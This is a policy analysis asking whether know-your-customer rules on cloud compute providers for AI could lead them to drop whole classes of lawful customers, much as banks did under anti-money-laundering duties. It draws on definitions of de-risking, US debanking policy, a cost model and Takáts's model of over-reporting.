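# De-risking in banking and what it suggests for know-your-customer duties on compute providers

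## Customer checks in banking and in cloud computing

Know-your-customer (KYC) duties require a business to find out who its customers are, who owns them and, under some rules, what they want the service for. They come from banking, where they are part of the anti-money-laundering (AML) duties that make banks identify customers, monitor transactions and report suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to write similar rules for companies that rent out servers over the internet. The plan has since widened because artificial intelligence (AI) developers do much of their work on rented machines. As AML duties grew stricter, many banks closed the accounts of whole classes of lawful customers, a practice that regulators call de-risking. Compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power for AI, might do the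 same to some of their customers.

### What a bank has to do

American banks' know-your-customer duties date from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. According to the news outlet GZERO Media, the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, added fuller programs for identifying customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists what these laws now require of banks.

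Before opening an account, a bank collects the customer's details and verifies them. If the customer is a company, the bank also identifies its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The usual US test is a stake of at least 25 percent, or substantial control. The bank then assesses how risky the customer is and investigates further where the risk looks higher. It monitors the account for as long as it stays open, and if something looks wrong, it files a report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that enforces these rules.

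Other countries have much the same list because they took it from the same source, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The Group of Seven set up FATF in 1989, and member countries write its 40 recommendations into their own law. Under Recommendation 10, as *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) summarizes it, financial institutions must verify clients' identities, identify beneficial owners and understand the purpose of the relationship. FATF also publishes lists of countries with weak safeguards and calls for extra checks on customers from them. A customer's country alone can therefore raise the cost of serving that customer.

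Governments gave this work to banks because banks can see what the police mostly cannot. A launderer has to move money through somebody's accounts, and the bank that holds those accounts knows the names and amounts and can stop a payment. The law firm Freshfields describes the aim as keeping criminals from playing "shell games" with bank accounts. A firm in this position is usually called a gatekeeper, a term FATF also applies to providers of professional services, according to *Whose Job is it to Protect the International Financial System?* from the British security think tank RUSI.

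The arrangement also keeps most of the cost off the public budget. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, and they put FinCEN's funding in the 2024 federal budget at $229 million. This comparison may overstate the gap, because other agencies also work on financial crime and the estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products. Even with a large allowance for both, private spending would be many times public spending.

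Egan and Heim write that US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and that few institutions complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply across the industry. Penalties have since grown much larger. In 2018 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid about $530 million over failures in its deposit machines, which *Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (2018) cites as a record. Egan and Heim conclude from the early years that a regulator of compute providers should be willing to impose real penalties. However, large fines also give a bank a reason to avoid any customer who might bring one.

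Some customers, such as foreign banks, make that risk especially hard to judge because they act for people the bank never meets. A bank on a small island usually has no direct access to US dollar payments, so it opens an account with a bank that does. The island bank is called the respondent, and the bank that gives it access is called the correspondent. When islanders receive wages or pay for imports in dollars, the correspondent handles payments for people whose identity only the respondent has checked. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, reports a decline in correspondent banking since 2011 that has especially affected small and fragile countries.

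Money services businesses put a bank in a similar position. These are non-bank firms that send remittances, exchange currency or cash checks, and they need bank accounts themselves. A remittance shop may take cash from several hundred migrants in a week and pay it into one account. The bank sees the total and has to trust the shop's records of the individual transactions.

### How AI developers rent computing power

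Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months. Egan and Heim report that the computing power used in training grew 55-million-fold between 2010 and 2023. Most developers cannot afford to buy and house the chips they need, so they rent them from cloud providers. The basic product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer runs its own software on the provider's servers, storage and networking. The provider also supplies the building, electricity and cooling, and bills by the hour for each chip.

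How much a provider learns about a customer depends on the size of the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, described the usual checks in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Providers had told the US government that they collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. A customer who wants thousands of chips has to negotiate with a sales team, and Egan and Heim suspect that providers already run something like a KYC check at that point, if only to make sure they get paid. A general duty to verify identity would add the most new work for small orders, because providers now know least about the customers who place them.

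*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that in April 2024 Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the global infrastructure-as-a-service market, which was worth roughly $180 billion, and that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu competed with them in some regions. The market also includes many smaller firms. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of cloud companies, data centers, web hosts and domain registries, describes most of its members as small or medium-sized.

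Cloud providers also sell capacity to resellers, which sell it on to their own customers. The provider cannot see those customers, in roughly the same way that a correspondent bank cannot see the customers of a respondent bank. The Bureau of Industry and Security complained in its proposal that foreign resellers might not track their customers' identities at all, which would leave investigators with nobody to ask.

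Governments see cloud providers as a checkpoint because a provider can shut off rented access at any moment. Once a chip has left the country, by contrast, the exporting government cannot call it back or control what the buyer does with it. Providers also count chip-hours for their invoices, so they know how much computing each customer has used without opening the customer's code or data. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) add that large providers are far fewer than banks and that each typically serves several AI firms. They propose that providers protect AI systems from theft, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, cut customers off. They point out that airlines, telephone companies and banks already do comparable work for the state.

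Allison and Triolo trace the American push for customer checks in cloud computing to three worries. The first is that hackers rent US servers, attack from them and move to new ones before anyone can identify them. This problem became more urgent after the 2020 SolarWinds breach, in which operators linked to Russia got into US government networks. The second is that Chinese companies could rent chips that export controls stopped them from buying. A visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security writes in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, spring 2026) that Shenzhen University used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon Web Services, and that this came out only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. The third worry is the safety of the most powerful AI models, whoever trains them.

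### The argument by analogy

The case for expecting de-risking by compute providers rests on five premises:

1. AML duties led banks to drop whole classes of lawful customers.
2. Banks did so because checking those customers cost more than the customers earned them, while wrongly refusing a lawful customer cost the bank nothing.
3. KYC duties on compute providers create the same balance of costs.
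4. The customers on the losing side would be small AI startups and people or companies linked to disfavored countries, meaning countries whose companies or residents face US export-control or sanctions limits.
5. The design of the rules can shift the balance.

The forecast about compute could be wrong even if the account of banks is right. It depends mostly on the claim that the balance of costs is the same in both industries. That claim has some support: under the 2024 proposal, as the Internet Infrastructure Coalition read it, a provider that failed to verify a foreign customer risked large civil fines and possibly criminal penalties. But cloud companies also have a reason to want small AI customers that seldom applies to banks and remittance shops. Allison and Triolo note that cloud companies even subsidize AI developers' research with free computing credits. A provider that gives away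 computing to win a startup presumably expects it to grow, and would weigh that growth against the cost of a check.

The claim that a wrongful refusal costs nothing should also be treated with caution. In written testimony to a US House subcommittee in February 2025, Campbell (2025) called for an end to the secrecy around account closures, so that the reasons would be given in writing. This is consistent with the claim, since a customer who never learns the reason has little to contest. Campbell's main concern, however, was that secrecy can hide improper government pressure on banks to drop disfavored customers. A bank that closes an account under such pressure is not making the cost calculation that the claim assumes, and a remedy for one cause might do little about the other.

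If rules can change the balance, as the last premise holds, a government could keep the checks and still protect the customers whom providers would otherwise turn away. If they can't, the argument is simply a reason to oppose KYC for compute.

### Who has compared banks with compute providers

Most published comparisons of banking and cloud computing recommend customer checks for compute providers. Egan and Heim wrote an early full-length comparison in 2023, after Microsoft's Brad Smith had called for KYC-style rules in AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls KYC for compute "a natural extension of its success in finance". The article on the Shenzhen case answers fears of surveillance by pointing to banks, which routinely collect customer information and flag suspicious activity. Arnold's *Algorithms of Evasion*, written for RUSI, recommends "compute-KYC" and liability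 standards for cloud companies. *It’s Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, presents banks' large compliance departments as an example for chip firms to follow.

Egan and Heim acknowledge the common criticism that bank KYC is costly and burdensome. Their review of its lessons covers the years of weak enforcement, the expense, and "structuring", where customers split up transactions to stay below a reporting threshold, but it does not cover account closures. To limit the burden, they propose that full checks would apply only above an amount of computing typical of the largest models, which in 2023 meant a handful of customers at a few rich providers. They expected most users to fall either far below that amount or well above it. Heim and colleagues expected their measures to have only a limited effect on competition,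 because the measures target workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

That is a good answer for the scheme they proposed, but a much weaker one for a rule without a threshold. The identity checks in the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal had no threshold and covered foreign customers of IaaS however small the account. Only the separate duty to report AI training was limited to large models. Egan and Heim had themselves suggested light checks for everyone and heavier ones above the threshold, so much depends on how light the basic checks are in practice.

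The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's response to Commerce's proposal is the closest published version of the de-risking argument. Commerce estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Coalition cited a 2022 Fenergo survey of global banks, in which a single KYC review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500, or roughly 13 to 115 times as much. The comparison probably makes the Coalition's case look stronger than it is, because Fenergo sells KYC software to banks and a bank's review of a client is likely to involve more work than identifying someone who rents a server. Still, $39 looks low for any customer with an ownership chain to trace.

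The Coalition predicted that vague rules and heavy penalties would lead providers to "err on the side of caution". It mainly expected them to check too much, demanding sensitive documents from every customer, including Americans, to be sure of identifying the foreign ones. It also warned that providers might have to turn away people living under repressive governments whose identity they could not verify. But it based that prediction on the text of the proposed rule and took only its cost figures from banking. Checking everyone too heavily and refusing to serve a whole group to avoid checking it are both forms of over-compliance, but they do different harm.

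Allison and Triolo also raise the possibility that foreign governments will fear that the US government could order a cloud company to cut off their AI developers. Such an order would differ from de-risking, in which a provider decides for its own commercial reasons to drop customers it could legally keep.

Nobody appears to have published the five-premise argument as a whole, and no study appears to have measured de-risking by compute providers. There has been little to measure. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, listed the 2024 proposal as not finalized when the database's editors collected the text in March 2025. The Shenzhen article reported in spring 2026 that cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers. A bill to extend export controls to remote access was still moving through Congress at the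 end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

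## What counts as de-risking

FATF, the US Congress and the US Treasury differ on whether de-risking includes refusing new customers and whether it includes decisions made for profit. An identity rule for compute providers would apply when someone tries to open an account, so many of the people refused would not yet be customers. The argument about compute also depends on providers refusing them to save money. A narrow enough definition of de-risking would therefore exclude these refusals.

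### Three official wordings

FATF announced its position on October 23, 2014. According to Money Laundering Bulletin's *FATF warns against wholesale de-risking*, the standards call on banks to close accounts only "on a case by case basis", where they cannot mitigate the risk of money laundering or terrorist financing. A bank breaks with the standards if it drops an entire class of customers without assessing "seriously and comprehensively" how risky they are and what controls might work for each of them. FATF (2015) extended this objection to cutting off entire countries. FATF was telling banks when it was acceptable to end customer relationships. It did not legally define de-risking or discuss refusing new customers.

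The U.S. Congress (2021) went further in section 6215 of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. It defined de-risking as action to end or limit a business relationship, or to "fail to initiate" one, instead of managing the risk as risk-based rules require. The definition covers single customers as well as whole categories. Congress also named some motives: profitability, reputational risk, a lower appetite for risk, regulatory burdens or unclear expectations, and sanctions regimes. It credited this list to FATF, whose 2015 statement has nearly the same one. De-risking therefore includes refusing new customers and can be motivated by profit. Congress wrote the definition only to tell the Treasury what to review, and did not prohibit de-risking or give refused customers a right to complain.

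The Treasury completed that review in April 2023 with a narrower definition. In a speech the next month, the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2023) described banks that "terminate or restrict business relationships indiscriminately with broad categories of customers". This wording drops "fail to initiate" and no longer mentions single customers. It also adds "indiscriminately", which narrows the definition further. According to Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*, a law firm's summary, the Treasury excluded "considered, risk-based decisions" about the risks a customer poses and what the bank can do about them. The Treasury did not include a motive in the definition, although it named profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions.

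| | FATF, 2014 | Congress, section 6215 | Treasury, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a new customer | Not mentioned | Counts | Not mentioned in the main definition |
| Dropping one customer | Acceptable if the bank cannot mitigate the risk | Counts if the bank avoids the risk instead of managing it | Does not count |
| Acting for profit | Not mentioned until 2015, then listed as a driver | Named as a driver | Counts if the decision is indiscriminate |

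Suppose a bank keeps the 40 remittance shops it already serves but decides never to accept another. That is de-risking under section 6215, but not on a literal reading of the Treasury's main definition, because the bank has neither ended nor restricted any relationship. A ban on new shops would fit a looser phrase the Treasury also used, which Davis Polk quotes, about "wholesale, indiscriminate decisions about broad categories of customers". Davis Polk notes that the Treasury recognized the lack of a generally accepted definition.

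For compute, it makes sense to combine the wordings and define de-risking as ending, refusing or restricting service to a whole class of lawful customers instead of judging and managing the risk each one poses. It has to include refusals because an identity rule would have most of its effect through them. Limiting it to whole classes excludes the ordinary mistakes that any provider makes about individual customers. The definition need not specify a motive, since a startup that cannot rent chips is in the same position whether the provider feared a fine or wanted to save on staff.

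### Prohibitions, reviews and unprofitable customers

A bank that refuses someone on a sanctions list is obeying the law, not de-risking. FATF treated such cases separately in 2015, when it called for a risk-based approach "without prejudice to rules-based measures such as targeted financial sanctions". Sanctions can still lead to de-risking, and both the same FATF statement and section 6215 list them among its drivers. This happens when a bank drops everyone from the listed people's country to avoid the work of checking who is on the list.

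Closing one account after a real review isn't de-risking under FATF's or the Treasury's definition. But it can be hard to tell a real review from a token one. A bank could open a file on each of the 40 remittance shops it serves, write "high risk" in every one and close all their accounts. FATF's wording helps a little, because it requires the bank to consider what controls might have contained the risk.

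Two US bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), suggested some more practical signs in a final rule that restricts their own examiners (Federal Register, 2026). To detect a hidden motive, they will look for poorly supported reasons and different treatment of similar parties. They also treat an action that shuts a whole group out of banking as possible evidence, because risks "are not likely to be so uniformly high" across a group. The regulators wrote this test for examiners, but it would work about as well for a bank or a cloud company. If a bank reviews 40 customers from one group separately and closes every account, it probably made a single decision about the group.

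Unprofitable customers are the hardest of these cases. A bank that closes every account with a balance below $500 because such accounts cost more to run than they earn is not de-risking, since the customers' risk plays no part in the decision. But suppose a remittance shop brings in $3,000 a year in fees and needs $8,000 a year of AML checks. Nearly all of the bank's loss on this customer comes from the duty to check. Davis Polk points out that the Treasury's idea of profitability includes compliance costs, so "unprofitable" and "too risky" can describe the same decision.

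One way to separate them is to ask whether the bank would have kept the customer if it had no duty to check. If so, the closure counts as de-risking, provided the bank dropped the whole class without looking for a cheaper way to manage the risk. A bank that instead offered the shops an account with a higher fee or a cap on cash deposits would be managing the cost. The Treasury's definition could leave out some of these closures because it excludes "considered" decisions, and a bank may consider a whole class carefully and still drop it. That would be a problem for anyone studying compute rules, because the argument is that firms will carefully calculate that small customers aren't worth checking.

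### Political debanking and the American debate since 2025

Americans now mostly call account closures "debanking", which usually means that a bank has refused to serve someone because of their politics, religion or unpopular line of business. Federal policy had already addressed the idea before 2025. Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025) reports that the OCC issued a fair-access regulation in the last weeks of the first Trump administration and that the Biden administration soon put it on hold.

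The White House's *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025), an executive order President Trump issued on August 7, 2025, targets "politicized or unlawful debanking", where a financial firm restricts services or worsens their terms because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the firm disfavors for political reasons. The definition covers potential customers, as section 6215 does, and it also covers single customers. Cost is not among the forbidden grounds, so the order doesn't reach a bank that drops all its remittance shops because the checks cost too much, even though that is de-risking in the Treasury's sense. The order does reach a bank that refuses one gun shop because its managers dislike guns, which isn't de-risking in that sense.

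The two do overlap. Under the order, banks should decide by "individualized, objective, and risk-based" analysis, which is close to what FATF has asked of them since 2014. The order also blames regulators for some closures. Its main example is "Operation Chokepoint", in which, according to the White House, regulators pushed banks away from lawful industries the regulators disfavored. A blanket ban on coal companies could also count as de-risking under section 6215, because it treats a whole class alike and Congress listed reputational risk among the drivers. FATF's objection fits such a ban less well, since it concerns customers whom banks drop over money laundering or terrorist financing.

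The order gave bank regulators 180 days to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and manuals, and 120 days to review banks for policies that encouraged debanking. In December, the OCC (2025) released preliminary findings on the nine largest national banks. The OCC and FDIC issued a joint rule in April 2026, which took effect on June 9. It bars examiners from criticizing a bank over reputation risk, meaning harm to its public image that has no clear and direct link to its financial or operational condition. It also bars them from pressing a bank to drop customers for their views, or solely for engaging in lawful but politically disfavored business. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve proposed similar limits on itself in February.

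The rule restricts only regulators. Some commenters asked the agencies to stop banks from debanking customers on their own initiative, but the agencies replied that this was outside the rule's scope. Sanctions duties and AML supervision continue, although examiners may not use AML concerns as a pretext for acting on reputation risk. A bank can therefore still refuse a remittance shop that it finds too expensive to check.

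The OCC published its full report on October 14, 2026. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, Axios, 2026) describes a review of nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of bank documents. The rejected customers came from both sides of politics. PNC declined credit to a media company after employees objected to its conservative owners, and Capital One turned away organizations that supported abortion rights as well as a gun rights group. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) adds that banks had policies restricting whole sectors, including coal, firearms, and oil and gas exploration.

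The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, called the evidence "irrefutable". It does seem strong for several individual cases, where employees wrote their reasons down. It is weak on scale, because Brown reports that the OCC could not determine how widespread the practice was. Brown also reports that political discrimination did not explain every refusal in the OCC's report. The OCC accepted that AML duties can justify turning a customer away, but warned that banks could use them as a pretext. Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) reports that some experts saw political motives in the OCC's report itself.

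In 2023 the Treasury was mainly concerned with small and medium-sized money services businesses, nonprofits working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments. *US Policy Landscape on De-Risking and Debanking* credits the 2025 order with reframing the debate. This matters for compute because the customers in question, small startups and people linked to disfavored countries, look much more like the Treasury's three groups than like a conservative media company, so a ban on political discrimination by cloud companies would do little for them.

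### Five invented compute cases

**A provider refuses a Chinese-owned firm that it would need a license to serve.** This isn't de-risking, because serving the firm without a license would be illegal. The provider could apply for one, and a provider that never applies for any customer is arguably avoiding risk instead of managing it. But until a license is granted, the restriction is the government's, and complaints about it belong with the licensing office.

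**The provider refuses the same firm for an amount of computing that needs no license.** The law allows this sale. If the provider turns the firm away because it refuses all Chinese-owned companies, this is de-risking. The provider might reply that small orders can add up to a large one. That risk is real, but the provider already meters usage for its invoices and could cap the account, which is the sort of control that is relevant under FATF's test. If the provider looked into this firm and found, say, that it had split one large job among six accounts to stay below the limit, refusing it would be a judgment about one customer, not de-risking.

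**A provider refuses a Singapore startup because one of its founders is Chinese.** This is de-risking even if the provider only ever refuses one such startup, because the same reason would apply to every company with a Chinese founder. The founder's nationality doesn't establish who controls the company or what it will do with the chips, but the provider could ask about both. If a parent company in China turned out to control the startup, a license requirement might apply, and this would become one of the previous two cases. The refusal probably wouldn't be "politicized debanking" under the 2025 order's definition, even if the order covered cloud companies, because nationality is neither a belief nor a business activity.

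**A provider stops all self-service sign-ups from one region.** Whether this is de-risking depends on what else the provider offers. If people in the region can still get an account by answering a salesperson's questions, the provider is applying heavier checks where it sees higher risk, as the risk-based approach allows. If the sales team only takes orders above $100,000 a year, smaller customers have lost access because of where they live. That is de-risking, and it resembles banks' exclusion of "whole countries or regions", which IFC Review's *The importance of managing money laundering and terrorist financing risk* describes as out of line with FATF's requirements. The Treasury's main definition might not cover it, because the people affected never had an account. The provider was pruning if it closed the sign-up page because it has no data center nearby and was losing money on slow connections.

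**A provider demands documents that a student cannot have.** Suppose every new customer must upload a company registration certificate. The provider never refuses the student, but the student cannot finish the form. "Fail to initiate" in section 6215 comes closest to describing this, although Congress wrote of actions taken "to" avoid a relationship, which suggests that the provider must intend to avoid the customer. The OCC and FDIC also considered whether intent should matter, when a commenter asked them to forbid supervisory actions that have the effect of discouraging a group, whatever the intent. They declined because necessary measures against financial risk can unintentionally hurt a group.

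A workable test for the student's case is who chose the document. If the law requires that certificate and allows no substitute, the fault lies in the law. If the provider chose the certificate, knows that requiring it excludes students and other individuals, and accepts no substitute such as a passport or university letter, the provider has refused a whole class without assessing anyone in it. This should count as de-risking, but it would be hard to detect because the provider's records would show an abandoned form and no refusal.

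## Why a bank drops a customer it may lawfully serve

A bank that cares only about money will keep a customer if

R > C + p × F

R is what the customer earns the bank in a year, after ordinary running costs. C is the yearly cost of the AML checks on that customer. F is what the bank would lose, including any fine, if a regulator punished it for a breach involving the customer, and p is the chance of that happening in a given year.

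Suppose a bank serves a large money transfer company and a small remittance shop. The numbers below are purely illustrative.

| | Large company | Small shop |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue (R) | $100,000 | $3,000 |
| Checks that cost the same for any customer of this type | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Monitoring that grows with the number of payments | $12,000 | $400 |
| Chance of a punished breach (p) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
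| Penalty (F) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Chance × penalty | $20,000 | $400 |
| Left for the bank | $60,000 | −$5,800 |

The bank drops the shop rather than the large company, even though the shop is 50 times less likely to get it into trouble. The fixed cost of checks is enough to cause this. Even if the bank knew that the shop was honest and could monitor its payments for free, it would lose $5,000 a year on the account, because someone has to read the shop's license, review its AML procedures and perhaps visit it, however little money the shop sends.

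The Treasury's 2023 strategy found that the cost of checking money transmitters (firms that send remittances) serving high-risk countries "often outweighs the revenue generated by these accounts", as quoted by Vixio, a regulatory news service.

Ordinary customers are much cheaper to check. ABA Banking Journal (2020) reports on a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, in which banks spent an average of $15 on customer due diligence for each new account, with a range of $5 to $44. These figures exclude later monitoring, but they suggest that banks drop customers over fixed costs only when those customers need far more than the ordinary checks.

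Bank size also matters. GAO's *Fighting Money Laundering* estimates that total compliance costs at 11 banks ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million in 2018. These costs were about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*.

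The bank could charge the shop another $6,000 a year, and some banks do something similar. Medium-sized transmitters told the Treasury that a few institutions would take them, for high fees and after months of vetting. But none of the banks in GAO's cost study charged customers directly for AML compliance. They restricted access to higher-risk products and services instead. One possible reason is that a surcharge would drive away honest customers and keep launderers. Launderers charge their criminal clients an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the money they move, so a shop that launders could easily pay a fee that would ruin an honest one.

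### From one refusal to a whole class

The calculation so far concerns one customer at a time. To keep the good shops and drop the bad ones, a bank would have to do the expensive checks on each of them. If it has 40 remittance shops and can't cheaply tell them apart, it has to use roughly the same p for all of them, and an honest owner can do little to change the result.

Some costs are also shared across all customers of the same type. Vixio reports that mid-sized banks told the Treasury they lacked staff with the skills to evaluate money transmitters. Suppose a bank hires a specialist for $120,000 a year. That adds $3,000 per transmitter if the bank serves 40 of them, but $12,000 if it serves ten. Each account the bank closes raises the cost of keeping the others, so a bank that starts by dropping its weakest transmitters may end up dropping all of them.

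The bank also has to rely on a remittance shop's own checks of its customers. Banks told the Treasury that they trusted large transmitters more because large transmitters have bigger compliance departments. A small shop is therefore at a double disadvantage, since it also earns the bank less. Recipients abroad are even harder to check. In GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2021), bank representatives complained about the cost of making sure that money sent to high-risk countries isn't used for crime, and noted that these countries often lack adequate and transparent safeguards.

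The possible penalty is also large. The economist Előd Takáts lists fines of $25 million for Riggs Bank, $24 million for Arab Bank and $50 million for AmSouth Bank, all for failing to report suspicious activity. The 40 shops in the example bring in $120,000 a year between them, so a fine like the one on Riggs would equal more than 200 years of that revenue. A large penalty F might not deter a bank if p, the chance of a punished breach, is tiny, but nobody knows p precisely. If p is 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 50,000, the expected penalty for each shop rises from $400 to $40,000. A manager who can't rule out the higher figure has a good reason to avoid this line of business altogether.

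The bank's calculation also leaves out most of the good the account does. If access to the shop is worth $20,000 a year to the migrants who use it, closing the account costs them far more than the $5,800 it saves the bank. But the bank doesn't receive that $20,000. Industry participants told the Treasury that they got no direct and tangible benefit from providing wider access, only benefits such as goodwill. Congress recognized part of this problem in the Anti-Money Laundering Act, which requires regulators to take into account that financial institutions spend "private compliance funds for a public and private benefit", as FinCEN (2026) explains in a proposed rule.

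Supervisors could correct the imbalance by penalizing banks for refusing good customers, but they have mostly penalized banks for accepting bad ones. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation but Lists Steps* (2023), an article from the law firm Ballard Spahr, argues that banks reject whole categories of customers because they fear examiners will judge them with hindsight if a customer turns out badly. The standard is also vague. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) reports that some examiners said they didn't know how much checking of money transmitters they could reasonably expect from banks. Their manual mentioned on-site visits and reviews of a transmitter's AML program, but the examination procedures didn't explain what these should involve. A bank that doesn't know how much checking is enough may do too much, which raises C, or give up the customers.

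At a conference covered in American Banker's *Banks face no-win scenario on AML de-risking*, Pamela Dearden of JPMorgan Chase compared banks to the ball in a Ping-Pong match between financial inclusion and regulatory scrutiny. Jennifer Shasky Calvery, then head of FinCEN, told bankers there that she expected them to assess customer relationships by risk and not leave whole lines of business. Regulators denied sending mixed messages, and a bank can in principle check its customers closely without abandoning whole lines of business. But regulators have backed their demand for checks with fines, while GAO describes their response to the closure of money transmitters' accounts as general guidance that discourages it. Since 2025, the American campaign against debanking has put some pressure on banks to keep customers, though mainly over closures for political reasons.

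### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

The same imbalance affects what banks report to the government. Consumer Finance Monitor says that over four million suspicious activity reports are filed a year and that nobody has faced an enforcement action for filing too many. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) presents the first formal model of AML enforcement and uses it to work out how this imbalance affects the value of the reports.

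The model has a government, a bank and a single money transfer that may or may not be laundering:

1. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer. If it does, it gets a signal that is usually right but sometimes wrong.
2. After seeing the signal, the bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. A bank that hasn't monitored can't report.
3. The government sees whether there is a report, but not the signal. It then decides how hard to investigate.
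4. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for an unnecessary report.

The fine has to be high enough to make the bank monitor but low enough that the bank doesn't report transfers that look clean. For example, if 1 transfer in 100 is laundering and the signal from monitoring is right 90 percent of the time, the chance of laundering is about 1 in 12 after a bad signal and about 1 in 900 after a good one. In this example, monitoring costs $10, a report costs $100, and the government would find out whether an unreported transfer was laundering 1 percent of the time.

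With these invented numbers, a bank facing a fine below roughly $230,000 would rather not monitor. If the fine is between $230,000 and $8.9 million, the bank monitors and reports only the transfers with a bad signal, which is what the government wants. Above $8.9 million, the expected fine for not reporting a clean-looking transfer exceeds $100, so the bank reports every transfer.

Reporting every transfer is as useless as reporting none, because it doesn't help the government decide where to look. In Takáts's model, the chance that the government prosecutes a launderer falls to what it would be without reports, but the bank still pays for monitoring and paperwork. The government would therefore catch more launderers if fines were lower. Takáts even finds that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government has more reason to investigate harmful crimes, and the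 higher chance of discovery already puts more pressure on the bank.

The American data that Takáts presents fit this account but don't prove it. FinCEN's fines for reporting failures rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and other depository institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The period is short, and prosecutions depend on much besides the quality of banks' reports.

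Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used better data from Italy. They compared banks' reporting before and after AML inspections, allowing for changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is evidence against the idea that any extra pressure produces useless reports, but it is compatible with the model, in which more pressure improves reporting until the fine passes the upper limit. The fines the Italian banks faced may have been below that limit.

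Takáts's model doesn't predict account closures, because it sets the bank's revenue from the transfer at zero and gives the bank no way to refuse the customer. If we add revenue and the option to refuse, high fines cause fewer closures than one might expect, because a bank that reports every transfer never pays a fine. In the example, this caps the bank's cost at $110 per transfer, however large the fine. The bank would keep any customer who brings in more than that and flood the government with reports.

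Fear of punishment would lead a bank to drop customers who could pay for their own paperwork only if the bank could be punished even after filing a report. Banks do face this risk. Takáts notes that regulators formally fine banks for not having proper procedures, but the practical test is whether those procedures catch suspicious transfers. A bank can also suffer a scandal over a customer it reported. It can protect itself with more thorough checks, but those cost money. In March 2018, GAO reported that some banks had closed money transmitters' accounts because of the high cost of the checks they considered necessary to minimize the risk of fines. In the inequality at the start, these banks would have had to raise C to lower p, and the accounts weren't worth the expense.

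A measure that reduces excessive reporting could make de-risking worse. Takáts suggests lower fines, a period in which banks that report well are safe from fines, and a fee for each report filed. The first two would probably also reduce account closures, because they make customers less risky to keep. The fee would encourage banks to drop customers whose payments often look suspicious, since the bank would pay each time it reported them. Takáts proposes that the government could return the fees to the industry, but this wouldn't help much, because a bank could still save money by dropping the customers it has to report most often.

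### The dispute over the Treasury's 2023 finding

The Treasury's strategy named profitability as the primary factor in banks' de-risking decisions. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2023) adds that profitability depends on factors such as a bank's resources and the cost of AML measures suited to the customer's risk. The other factors in the strategy largely match the motives Congress had named in section 6215.

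Davis Polk objected that the Treasury's strategy played down the government's role by minimizing the soaring compliance costs and enforcement risk that make these accounts "economically unviable" for many institutions. Consumer Finance Monitor was harsher, calling the Treasury's explanation arguably circular and suggesting that the department was deflecting a demand from Congress to fix the problem. Both law firms advise financial companies, which have an interest in blaming regulators, but that doesn't make the objection wrong.

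In the Treasury's defense, it never treated profit and regulation as separate causes, because it counted compliance costs as part of profitability. But this makes its finding much less informative. A customer is unprofitable whenever C + p × F is greater than R, so "banks drop unprofitable customers" is close to a restatement of the inequality. We can't learn from it whether the revenue was too low, the required checks were too expensive or the bank was too afraid of a fine. The critics are right about this, but it doesn't follow that the state is responsible for all of C and p. Criminals do use some of these businesses, and a shop that brings in $3,000 a year couldn't pay for much checking under any rules.

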